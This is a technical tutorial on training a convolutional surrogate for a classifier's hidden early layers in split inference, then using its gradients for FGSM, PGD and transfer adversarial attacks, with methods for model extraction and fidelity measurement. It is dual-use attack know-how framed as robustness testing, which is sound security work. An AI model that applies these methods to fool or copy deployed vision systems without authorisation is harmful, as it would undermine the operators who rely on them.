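# Imitating a classifier's hidden early layers with a convolutional surrogate: training, fidelity and transfer attacks

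## A classifier whose first layers are hidden

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. For example, a battery-powered camera's processor may be too small for a full image classifier, so the camera runs only the first layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns a class such as "bicycle". Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, say that small devices are short of computing power, memory, battery and room to shed heat.

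A security tester can't directly use the standard attacks to measure how easily someone could fool this classifier, because those attacks need derivatives of the whole network and part of it sits inside the camera. One solution is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to turn the same pictures into the same transmitted numbers, and to take the missing derivatives from it.

A network is a chain of layers, each of which does a fairly simple calculation on the previous layer's output. In many image classifiers, the early layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same at every position, a grid responds to one local pattern, such as a vertical edge, wherever it occurs in the image. A convolutional layer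 applies many grids and usually passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero.

The numbers that leave the hidden layers are called features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a layer that turns it into 64 grids of the same height and width outputs 65,536. Features can take more bandwidth than the video they came from, so the video-standards group MPEG is drafting a compression format for them, which its *Feature coding for machines* page lists as ongoing.

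In symbols, the classifier under test, the target, is

F(x) = c(e(x))

where x is the input, e is the front (the hidden early layers), c is the tail (the later layers) and z = e(x) stands for the features. A surrogate front is s(x). Cutting the network in two changes nothing about its answers, since, as Li and colleagues point out, the output of one stage is the complete input of the next. Where the front ends depends on where the tester can look. *Position Matters* (2026), a study of split vision transformers (image networks built on attention instead of convolution), counts the dropping and shuffling of features on the device as part of the device's function. A compression step ahead of the point of observation belongs to e for the same reason.

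### Two attacks that follow the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit the change with ε, the most that any single pixel value may move. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, they often set ε to 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

The attacker uses a gradient to find a harmful change within that bound. Let L(F(x), y) be the loss, which grows as the scores move away from the correct class y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the entries in one pass from the last layer back to the input.

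Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y))

1. Run x through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient at the input.
3. Throw away the sizes of the entries and keep their signs.
4. Move every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its sign, and clip anything that falls outside the valid range.

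Discarding the sizes would be the best possible move if the loss were a linear function of the input, because each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others and should change by the full amount. Linearity also explains why tiny changes do so much damage. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the move shifts the output by εmn. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, that is about 0.9 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 45 for a 224-by-224 one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough for this reasoning to apply. A single step with ε = 0.1 gave them an error rate of 87.15% on a convolutional network for small colour photos (rescaled, so this ε is not directly comparable with the 0.031 above).

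Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of the one large one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(xᵗ), y)))

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take an FGSM-like step of size α, smaller than ε.
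3. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, and perhaps start again from other random points.

To push the classifier towards a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This is a good reason to trust PGD as a test when the gradient is correct, but a failed run with a wrong gradient is almost no evidence that the classifier is robust.

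### What hiding the front withholds

Both formulas call for ∇ₓL, and by the chain rule it splits at the features:

∇ₓ L = J_e(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(c(z), y), evaluated at z = e(x)

The right-hand factor gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each feature, and anyone who has the tail and the current z can compute it. J_e(x) is the front's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value. For the small example above, it has 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 200 million entries. Backpropagation computes the product without constructing the full matrix, but it needs the front's weights and intermediate values to do so. Without them, the tester knows how the features should change but can't calculate how to change the pixels to produce that effect.

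Knowing z is not enough to determine the Jacobian, because z is the front's output at one input and the Jacobian describes how that output changes nearby. A tester who can feed the front chosen inputs could measure this change directly by raising each pixel value slightly in turn and recording how the features change. For the 32-by-32 image, this takes 3,072 extra queries per gradient, so 40 steps of PGD on one image would take about 123,000. A trained surrogate supplies J_s(x) in place of J_e(x) with one backward pass and no further queries, but the accuracy of its gradient depends on how well it imitates the front.

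### Where the front is hidden, and what an outsider can see

In split inference, what an outsider can observe depends on their position. The server's operator has the tail and receives z but never sees the image, which is the adversary's position in *Position Matters*. The camera's owner can choose x and perhaps read the returned class, but knows nothing about the tail. An eavesdropper between the two may see only z. Training a surrogate requires x and z for the same input, so the tester has to combine two of these positions. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) assumes such access and uses fewer than 4,096 image-feature pairs, though for the reverse task of reconstructing images from features. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (2025) describes transmitted features as privacy-preserving because they no longer resemble raw images. That doesn't prevent surrogate training,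 which only requires each z to be paired with the x that produced it.

Encryption makes a bigger difference. In Li and colleagues' system, the device encrypts z under a key it keeps, and the servers compute on the ciphertext without decrypting it, so nobody outside the device holds a usable pair. The system is slow, taking roughly 1,030 seconds per image on a benchmark of small photos. Split learning, where the two machines also train the network together, exposes more than split inference. At each training step, the server sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which is the tail's half of the chain rule (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, 2025).

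A trusted execution environment can hide the front on the same machine as the tail. It is a protected area of a processor, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, whose contents even the operating system cannot read. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a whole network there can slow it fiftyfold, so designers protect only part of the network and run the rest on an ordinary graphics chip. The front is hidden only in designs that protect the first layers; others protect the last layers or the largest weights. The outsider may control the operating system, and can choose x, read the tail's weights and read every value from the first unprotected layer onwards.

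Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023) designed such a scheme, *Pelta*, to defend against adversarial examples in federated learning. Many participants train a shared model and each holds a full copy, so a dishonest participant can craft attacks locally and use them on everyone else. Pelta keeps the first layers' weights, outputs and Jacobians in a TrustZone enclave. The participant is left with the gradient at the first readable layer, which has the shape of that layer rather than of an image. Queyrut and colleagues say the attacker's remaining option is to train a stand-in for the shielded layers, and argue that this gets harder as the enclave covers more of the model.

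A preprocessing step can lack a useful Jacobian even when the tester can see every value. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The tester may have the full code, the input x, the rounded image and all the weights. But the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to x is also zero there, and PGD can't use it to choose a step.

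The image processor in a camera combines both obstacles. It turns the sensor's RAW measurements into an ordinary RGB image through steps such as denoising and sharpening, and *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes its hardware modules as proprietary, non-differentiable and behaving in ways unknown to the user. Its inputs and outputs can still be recorded. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) collected pairs of RAW inputs and RGB outputs and trained a convolutional network on them. The "features" here are an RGB image, and the tail is an RGB classifier whose gradients they had.

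### Known tail or unknown tail

These settings fall into two cases that call for different tests. In the first, the tester has the tail and only needs to imitate the front. This case covers the camera processor, the preprocessing step, the enclave around the first layers, and split inference when the server's operator does the testing. The right-hand factor of the chain rule is then exact, and all the error comes from J_s.

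If the attacker cannot access the tail either, both factors are estimates. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) studies this case, with an attacker who has access to neither the device's layers nor the server's but intercepts the features passed between them. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the attacker has the early layers but not the later ones and so does not need a surrogate front.

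NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their degree of access (2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none beyond the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores, and everything in between is gray-box. A hidden front with a known tail is clearly gray-box, but the label is less clear when both parts are unknown. *Exploiting Edge Features* calls the two components black-box, but an attacker who reads the features has more access than NIST's black-box attacker, who sees only final predictions. Queyrut and colleagues call their own setting restricted white-box. It is more useful for a reviewer to ask which values the tester could read, and whether the tester could choose the inputs, than to rely on the name.

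### Substitute models and stand-in gradients

Attacks that use an imitation of the target model predate attacks on split inference. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had access only to the label that a remote classifier returned for each input they chose. They trained a local network on those labels, used its gradients to craft adversarial examples, and submitted these to the remote classifier. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack works because examples made for one model tend to mislead others trained for the same task, a property called transferability. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that the imitation need not be a neural network. Using a logistic regression trained on 800 queries, they made models hosted by Amazon and Google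 misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the crafted inputs.

Papernot and colleagues called their imitation a substitute; "proxy" and "surrogate" mean much the same. "Fidelity", the term for how good the imitation is, is less precise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* as how closely the substitute matches the target, which leaves open whether to compare labels, features or gradients.

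A substitute of this kind replaces the entire classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, replaced a single component, and only for half of the calculation. They were studying defences that seemed strong because some part of them gave no usable gradient. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs as follows when the awkward part is the front:

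1. Send the current input through the real front and record z = e(x).
2. Send z through the tail, compute the loss, and backpropagate as far as z.
3. Carry that gradient the rest of the way through the stand-in, giving J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the result.

If the preprocessing barely alters the image, the stand-in can be the identity function, so the backward pass skips that step. Otherwise the attacker needs a differentiable function close to the real component. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often takes more steps.

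When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real component with the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA therefore requires running the real front at every step of the attack, so a set of recorded pairs is not enough. A tester who has only the recordings must run the surrogate in both directions and then present the finished image to the target, which makes it a transfer attack even when the tail is known exactly.

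## Collecting the pairs and training the convolutional surrogate

Training a surrogate front is a regression problem. The tester adjusts the weights of s until s(x) comes close to the recorded features, usually by reducing the mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference averaged over all features and images. This doesn't require class labels. The images and the network architecture, both chosen before training, limit how closely s can match the features.

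### What to record, and how much of it

A pair consists of an input x, which must be the array that entered the front, and the feature array that the front produced from it. If the device shrinks each photo before its first layer and the tester records the full-size photo, the shrinking becomes part of e and the surrogate has to reproduce it. Sending one image through twice is also a useful check for randomness in the front. If the two feature arrays differ, some error will remain however many pairs the tester collects, and the best a surrogate can do under MSE is output the average feature array for each image.

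Features carry more information per query than labels do. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, copied image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. Their standard test was to train a simple classifier on top of the copy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photos in ten classes, this classifier got 75.5% right when the copy had been trained on the encoder's output numbers and 66.9% when the copy had been trained on class labels. With the original encoder, it got 79.0%.

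A whole encoder is harder to copy than a few early layers, so query counts from such studies are a guide to trends but probably overstate how many queries a front requires. A convolutional front applies the same weights at every position, which turns one image into many training examples. If the front is a single 3-by-3 convolution on a colour image, each output channel has 27 weights and one bias. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 positions, so it gives 1,024 equations for those 28 unknowns. Without an activation function, ordinary least squares would recover the layer from that image alone, provided its content is varied enough. Deeper fronts need more data because the values between their layers are unknown, but 4,000 images of this size still contain about four million overlapping patches. The practical way to choose the number of pairs is to train on a quarter of them, then half, then all,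 and to keep collecting while the error on fresh images is still falling.

The choice of images matters at least as much as the number. Dziedzic and colleagues copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by querying it with photos of house numbers. With an MSE loss, the copy's CIFAR-10 score rose from 36.1% at 500 queries to 59.3% at 10,000, but only to 61.6% at 50,000. With 9,000 queries drawn from CIFAR-10's own test images, the same loss gave 75.5%.

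Another of their experiments suggests that the tester doesn't need the target's training data. They copied an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photos, using 50,000 queries and an MSE loss. On CIFAR-10, the copy scored 75.7% when the queries came from CIFAR-10 and 51.0% when they came from ImageNet, the encoder's own training set. On STL-10, a set of larger photos, CIFAR-10 queries gave 27.3% and ImageNet queries gave 49.5%. The copy did best on pictures like the ones in its queries. A tester should therefore collect images similar to those the attack will start from, which the tester also chooses.

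Poorly matched query images do less harm when the copy is trained on features than when it is trained on labels. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) measured how often a classifier built on the copy agreed with one built on the original. When house-number images replaced CIFAR-10 images as queries, agreement fell from 0.785 to 0.507 for a copy trained on features and from 0.712 to 0.192 for one trained on labels. Noise works worse than mismatched photos. When Papernot and colleagues queried remote classifiers with Gaussian noise, their substitutes learned nothing.

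Adding a little noise to real images gives the tester direct information about the front's slope. If the tester records the features at x and at x + r, where r is small, the difference is roughly J_e(x) · r. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tested training on noisy copies with a handwritten-digit classifier as the target. They made 2,100 copies of a set of 100 images, added random noise of varying strength, and trained a substitute to match the target's class scores under MSE. Adversarial examples crafted on this substitute needed an average change of 1.57 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to fool the target. With a substitute trained on the same number of copies without noise, the average was 3.10, and with full access to the target it was 1.25. Their attack checked each candidate against the real target, so the gain may be different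 for a tester who can't do that.

The noise should span the sizes of change the attack will use. Hashemi and colleagues used eight strengths, from 2/255 to 16/255, for one of their substitutes for a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. The method did less well against a defence that replaces each image with the nearest output of a generative network. It succeeded on 80% of images, but only 15 were tested. They suspected that the generator was removing most of the noise before it reached the classifier, so the recorded scores hardly varied. A front that heavily smooths or rounds its input would cause the same problem.

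A network with a million weights can reproduce its training pairs closely and still do badly on new images, so the tester needs to keep two sets of pairs out of training. The tester uses the validation pairs to decide when to stop training. Because the tester keeps whichever version of the network scores best on these pairs, the validation error is slightly too low. The tester uses the test pairs only once, to measure the final error. Noisy copies of an image have to go in the same set as the original, and frames from the same video have to stay together, because otherwise the test measures how well the network memorized its training pairs.

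### Letting the surrogate choose the next inputs

A tester who can query the front need not fix the images in advance. Papernot and colleagues used the half-trained substitute to pick further queries, in a procedure they called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

1. Collect a small set S₀ of inputs that resemble the real ones. For handwritten digits they used 150 images.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute.
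3. Send every input in the current set to the target and record the label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labelled inputs.
5. For each input x, take the row of the substitute's Jacobian that belongs to the label the target gave. Keep only the signs of its entries, and create a new input x + λ · sign(row). Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

Moving along the signs of that row puts the new query where the substitute's score for the class is changing quickly, so an error in the substitute there is likely to matter. With a step size of λ = 0.1, six rounds raised the substitute's accuracy on digits from 24.86% to 81.20%. Starting instead from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad gave an accuracy of 67.00%. Raising λ to 0.3 reduced the share of examples that fooled the target at ε = 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%.

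The set doubles in every round, so the number of queries grows quickly. In their follow-up work on transferability, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then added only 400 randomly chosen new inputs per round. This cut the full run from 102,400 queries to 3,600. They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past the valid range, where clipping undoes them. With the reversal alone, the substitute matched 89.28% of the target's labels, up from 78.01%, and with both changes it still matched 82.90%.

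All of this depends on labels, and a front returns none. Its Jacobian has 65,536 rows in the small example, one per feature, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. A tester who has the tail can replace the substitute's score with the class score c(s(x)) and compute the gradient through the real tail and the surrogate front. This is close to retraining on attack inputs. A tester who doesn't know the tail can draw a new random vector v in each round, with one entry per feature, and step along sign(J_s(x)ᵀ · v). Papernot and colleagues tested only the version with labels. Both adaptations also require a front that answers new queries, so neither helps someone working from a fixed set of recordings, who can only choose which of them to train on.

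### Features without their inputs

A split-learning server, which never sees x, has no pairs at all. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, showed that such a server can still build a working copy of the front if it knows the architecture. Their method guesses the image and the weights together:

1. Start with a random image x̃ and a network of the front's architecture with random weights.
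2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust x̃ by gradient descent, to reduce the MSE between the network's output and the observed z. Add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images.
3. Hold x̃ fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the same MSE.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither makes progress.

Adjusting both at once often worked badly. The finished clone classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly with one hidden layer and 63.3% with six, compared with 98% for the original. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photos, the clone scored 58.03% with one hidden layer and 18.54% with six, compared with 71% for the original.

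Many combinations of image and weights give identical features. For example, halving every pixel value and doubling the first layer's weights leaves z unchanged. The smoothness penalty rules out grainy images, but it doesn't determine the true brightness or contrast. A clone may therefore reproduce z perfectly on its own guessed images but respond at the wrong strength to real ones. For a security test, even a few true pairs are a much better starting point, because they fix the scale and remove the need to know the architecture.

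### Why the surrogate is made of convolutions

Like the early layers it imitates, a convolutional surrogate computes each output from a small patch of its input and uses the same weights at every position, so the tester doesn't need data to train either property into it. A fully connected layer from a 32-by-32 colour image to 64 feature grids of the same height and width would have about 201 million weights, while a 3-by-3 convolution between them has 1,792 parameters, including biases.

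Some experimental evidence supports this choice. Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitute architectures on digits and found transfer rates between 43.48% and 75.74%. The substitute that copied the target's design transferred best, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. The number and size of the layers mattered less. Sha and colleagues likewise found that a mismatched architecture had little effect when they copied encoders.

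Between the convolutions there have to be activation functions. Without them, two layers in a row compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear layer. Two 3-by-3 convolutions collapse into one 5-by-5 convolution (apart from effects at the image border), and twenty layers collapse in the same way. The Jacobian of such a network is one fixed matrix, identical for every image, whereas the target's Jacobian changes from image to image as its activations switch on and off. The usual remedy is a ReLU after each convolution, which replaces negative values with zero.

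### How much of the image each feature covers

The width of the patch that can influence one feature is its receptive field. For a stack of layers with kernel widths kᵢ and strides sᵢ (the stride is the number of positions that the kernel moves at a time), it is

r = 1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1) · s₁s₂…sᵢ₋₁

Each layer widens the patch by kᵢ − 1 of its input positions, which are several pixels apart if earlier layers skipped positions. For example, the first two blocks of VGG16, a widely used convolutional classifier from 2014, each have two 3-by-3 convolutions and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 square.

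| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | r so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Max pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Each feature at the end of the second block depends on a patch 16 pixels wide. The output stride, the product of all the strides, is 4, so neighbouring features depend on patches 4 pixels apart.

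Suppose the tester builds a surrogate from two 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 2. The output stride is 4, so the feature grid has the right height and width and training runs without errors. But the receptive field is only r = 1 + 2 + 2 · 2 = 7 pixels wide, and a 7-by-7 patch holds 49 of the 256 pixels that determine the real feature. Training cannot recover the influence of the other 207. This also affects the gradient, because a pixel well inside the image affects 16 positions in each of the real front's output grids, but on average only about 3 in each of the surrogate's.

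A third 3-by-3 convolution with stride 1 brings r to 15, which is one pixel short of the real patch, and the two patches are also misaligned. With the usual one-pixel border of zeros at every convolution, the real patch for output position j runs from pixel 4j − 6 to pixel 4j + 9, while the surrogate's runs from 4j − 7 to 4j + 7. The surrogate therefore misses two columns on one side and includes an unneeded one on the other. A fourth layer widens its patch to 23 pixels, which covers the whole real patch. A patch that is too wide is a much smaller problem than one that is too narrow, since training can push the unneeded weights towards zero, though this takes some extra data.

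If the architecture is unknown but the front accepts chosen inputs, the tester can measure the patch of pixels that each feature depends on. The tester changes one pixel by a large amount, records the features again, and notes the positions where they changed. A ReLU or a max-pooling layer can hide the change on any one image, so the tester has to repeat the measurement on several images and pixels. For the VGG16 front, the changed region would be at most 4 positions wide, which at a stride of 4 implies a patch about 16 pixels wide. If features change across the whole grid, the front contains an operation that combines information from across the image, and a small stack of convolutions will not reproduce it.

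### What such a network can and cannot copy

Several common components have an exact convolutional equivalent. A convolution is one, given a kernel at least as large and the same stride and border handling. So is batch normalisation in a finished network. During training this step rescales each channel using the statistics of the current batch of images, but at inference the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed numbers, and

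γ · (w∗x + b − μ)/√(σ² + δ) + β

At inference, a convolution with weights w followed by batch normalization is equivalent to a single convolution with weights γw/√(σ² + δ) and an adjusted bias that includes β. Here γ and β are learned constants, σ² is the stored variance, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A few convolutions and ReLUs can also reproduce max pooling exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

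The first step of a vision transformer is also a convolution. It cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each by the same matrix, which is equivalent to applying a 16-by-16 kernel with stride 16. The transformer then adds a learned vector that depends on the square's position. A plain convolution can't add this vector because it treats every position alike, except near the border, where zero padding reveals the edge. The tester can supply two extra input channels holding each pixel's row and column number, or add a learned constant at each output position. Leaving out the constant wouldn't change the step's Jacobian, since an added constant doesn't affect the derivative, but every later layer would receive the wrong values.

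A convolutional surrogate can't reproduce attention exactly, because each output of an attention layer is a weighted average over all the squares, with weights that depend on the image. A deep convolutional network with a receptive field as wide as the image might approximate this for similar-looking photos, but a shallow one can't. Rearrangements fail for a related reason. A stack of convolutions can shift an image by a few pixels if its patch is wide enough, but it can't mirror the image, because mirroring moves a pixel at the edge across the full width and leaves one at the centre in place, while a convolutional filter does the same thing everywhere. Fronts that shuffle their features before sending them pose the same problem, and if the shuffle is random each time, even a network with coordinates can only output an average.

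The surrogate's internal filters don't have to resemble the target's. Reordering a hidden layer's channels, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the output unchanged, and a layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings. Multiplying one channel's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 also changes nothing, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Comparing weights would therefore reveal very little about a surrogate's quality. The order of the output channels does matter, because the tail applies different weights to each one. The MSE enforces this order by comparing the surrogate's output with the target's channel by channel.

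### The training loop

In the loop below, an epoch is one pass through the training pairs, and Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

```
divide the pairs by original image: 80% train, 10% validation, 10% test
std[c] = standard deviation of feature channel c over train
s      = convolutional network with random weights
opt    = Adam(weights of s, learning rate 0.001)
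best   = infinity
wait   = 0

repeat, at most 200 epochs:
    for each batch (x, z) of train, in random order:
        loss = mean of ((s(x) - z) / std)^2
        backpropagate the loss to the weights of s
        take one Adam step

    val = the same mean over validation, without changing weights
    if val < 0.999 * best:
        best = val;  save s;  wait = 0
    else:
        wait = wait + 1
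        if wait == 5:   divide the learning rate by 10
        if wait == 15:  stop

reload the saved s
report the plain mean of (s(x) - z)^2 over test
```

Dividing by std gives every channel equal weight. Under plain MSE, a channel with values in the hundreds would dominate the loss, and the network could fail to learn a channel with small values that the tail relies on. A channel that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the code should set a small minimum value for std. The final line uses plain MSE so that other people can compare the figure.

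The settings are ordinary. Sha and colleagues used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, and Dziedzic and colleagues mostly used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 64 or 256. Hashemi and colleagues trained one of their substitutes for ten epochs at 0.001 and five more at 0.0001, much as the loop lowers the learning rate when progress stalls.

If training images are randomly flipped or recoloured to enlarge the dataset, each altered image must be run through the classifier's real early layers to record its features. Ordinary classifier training can reuse the original label because the object in the image is still the same. The recorded features can't be reused this way, and flipping them along with the image generally doesn't give the correct features either, because the layers' filters are not symmetric.

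### Why MSE and not a contrastive loss

Studies of copied encoders seem at first to favour a contrastive loss, which rewards the copy when its output for an image is close to the original's output for that image and far from the original's outputs for the other images in the batch. Dziedzic and colleagues compared InfoNCE, the most common contrastive loss, with MSE on the CIFAR-10 encoder, using house-number photos as queries. They scored each copy by its CIFAR-10 accuracy, which was 79.0% for the original encoder.

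| Queries | MSE | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% |

MSE did better with few queries but stopped improving as the number of queries grew. The gap was wider on the ImageNet encoder with 200,000 queries, at 56.1% against 79.0%.

Sha and colleagues found larger differences still with their method, Cont-Steal. Let sᵢ be the copy's output for one randomly altered version of image i, and tᵢ the original encoder's output for another. The loss for image i is

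−log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(sim(sᵢ, tₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(sᵢ, sₖ)/τ) ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant. When they copied a CIFAR-10 encoder using STL-10 photos, agreement with the original was 0.841, against 0.479 for MSE. On a second encoder, accuracy was 0.714 against 0.457. With CIFAR-10 photos as queries, the gain in agreement on that second encoder was only 0.055. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Cont-Steal also altered its images at random and the MSE version did not.

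These results don't carry over to a hidden front, because both groups trained a new classifier on top of each copy. A copy could therefore score well by producing useful features, even if they differed from the original's. In one of Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, an InfoNCE copy of a house-number encoder scored 86.2% on house numbers, whereas a perfect copy would have matched the original's 80.5%.

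The tail is fixed, so the surrogate has to reproduce the actual feature values. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a surrogate whose features were all three times too large could score perfectly and still give the tail unusable input. Cont-Steal also uses two different alterations of an image, and trains the copy to give similar outputs for versions that differ in position or colour. Early features should change when position or colour changes, so a surrogate trained this way would have a Jacobian that is too small in those directions. MSE on matching pairs is the better choice, and the plateau in the table is a reason to examine the query images closely before attributing it to the loss.

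### When training goes wrong

The most common failure is a plateau, where the training and validation errors fall for a while and then level off together at a high value. The surrogate's receptive field may be too narrow, or the front may contain an operation that convolutions can't express. The front may also be random, which can be checked by sending the same image through it twice. Mapping the error by position and channel helps find the cause. Error along the border points to a difference in padding, and a few bad channels may be stuck at zero behind a final ReLU. Training on just ten pairs is another useful test. If the surrogate can't get the error close to zero on those, more data won't help. Success on ten pairs proves little, because even a badly designed network can memorise them.

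When the network overfits, the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises. The training loop limits the harm by keeping the version with the lowest validation error, but the gap between the two errors means the network is too large for the number of pairs. Adding more images helps most. The next best remedy is to add noisy copies of the existing images and record the real front's outputs for them, followed by reducing the number of channels.

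A surrogate can learn the right patterns at the wrong scale, so that its features rise and fall with the real ones but the MSE is poor. If the true features average zero and the surrogate's are exactly twice as large, the normalised MSE is 1, no better than always predicting the mean, although the two are perfectly correlated. Fitting a line z ≈ a · s(x) + b for each channel on the validation pairs reveals the problem, since a should be near 1 and b near 0. The cause is usually inconsistent data handling, such as pixel values that range from 0 to 255 in one place and from 0 to 1 in another. If every channel is off by the same factor, the signs of J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L are still correct as long as ∇_z L comes from the real features, so FGSM and PGD would take the same steps. If the factors differ between channels, the channels' contributions to the gradient are weighted wrongly, which can flip signs.

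Misaligned feature maps can be mistaken for a plateau. Different padding may shift the surrogate's grid one position away from the real one, which in the VGG16 example is an error of 4 pixels. A network with a wide receptive field will often learn to compensate, but one with a tight receptive field can't and produces blurred features. To check for misalignment, one can shift the surrogate's output by one position in each direction and recompute the error, which will drop sharply at one of the shifts if this is the problem. Saving the channels in a different order in some of the recordings has a similar effect. If the normalised error never falls below about 1, the pairs themselves are most likely wrong, for instance because each image is paired with the previous image's features.

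## What the mean squared error says about fidelity

The training loop ends by printing the mean squared error on images that played no part in training. For N test images with D features each, this is

MSE = (1/ND) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (s(xᵢ)ⱼ − e(xᵢ)ⱼ)²

where i runs over the images and j over the features. Suppose it comes out at 0.01. That could be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how much the real features vary. Even an excellent value leaves open whether the tail will put the imitated features in the same class as the real ones.

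### Putting the error on a scale

The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, is 0.1 here. This is the typical size of the error in one feature, in the features' units. Those units are arbitrary. If the front multiplied all its outputs by 10 and the tail divided them by 10, the classifier would behave exactly as before, but the same relative error would give an MSE 100 times larger.

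Normalised MSE removes the units by dividing by the variance of the real features:

NMSE = MSE / V, where V = (1/ND) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (e(xᵢ)ⱼ − ēⱼ)²

Here ēⱼ is the average of feature j over the test images, so V is the error of a baseline that always outputs the average features. An NMSE of 0 means a perfect match, and an NMSE of 1 means the surrogate is no better than the baseline. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) normalises all its errors in this way. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds another network's internal values from a small number of active units, so measuring its fidelity is much the same problem. An MSE of 0.01 gives an NMSE of 0.01 if the feature variance is 1, but 0.5 if the variance is 0.02, which means the surrogate has removed only half of the baseline's error.

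Explained variance, often written R², is usually 1 − NMSE, which makes it 0.99 and 0.5 in these two cases. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers it to the raw error, which depends on scale, and reports 0.9978 on test images. Some papers, such as *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), instead subtract the ratio of the error's variance to the features' variance from 1. This formula ignores any constant offset, so a surrogate whose features were all exactly 5 too high would score a perfect 1 and still feed the tail the wrong values. The version based on MSE is safer for a hidden front because it counts the offset as error.

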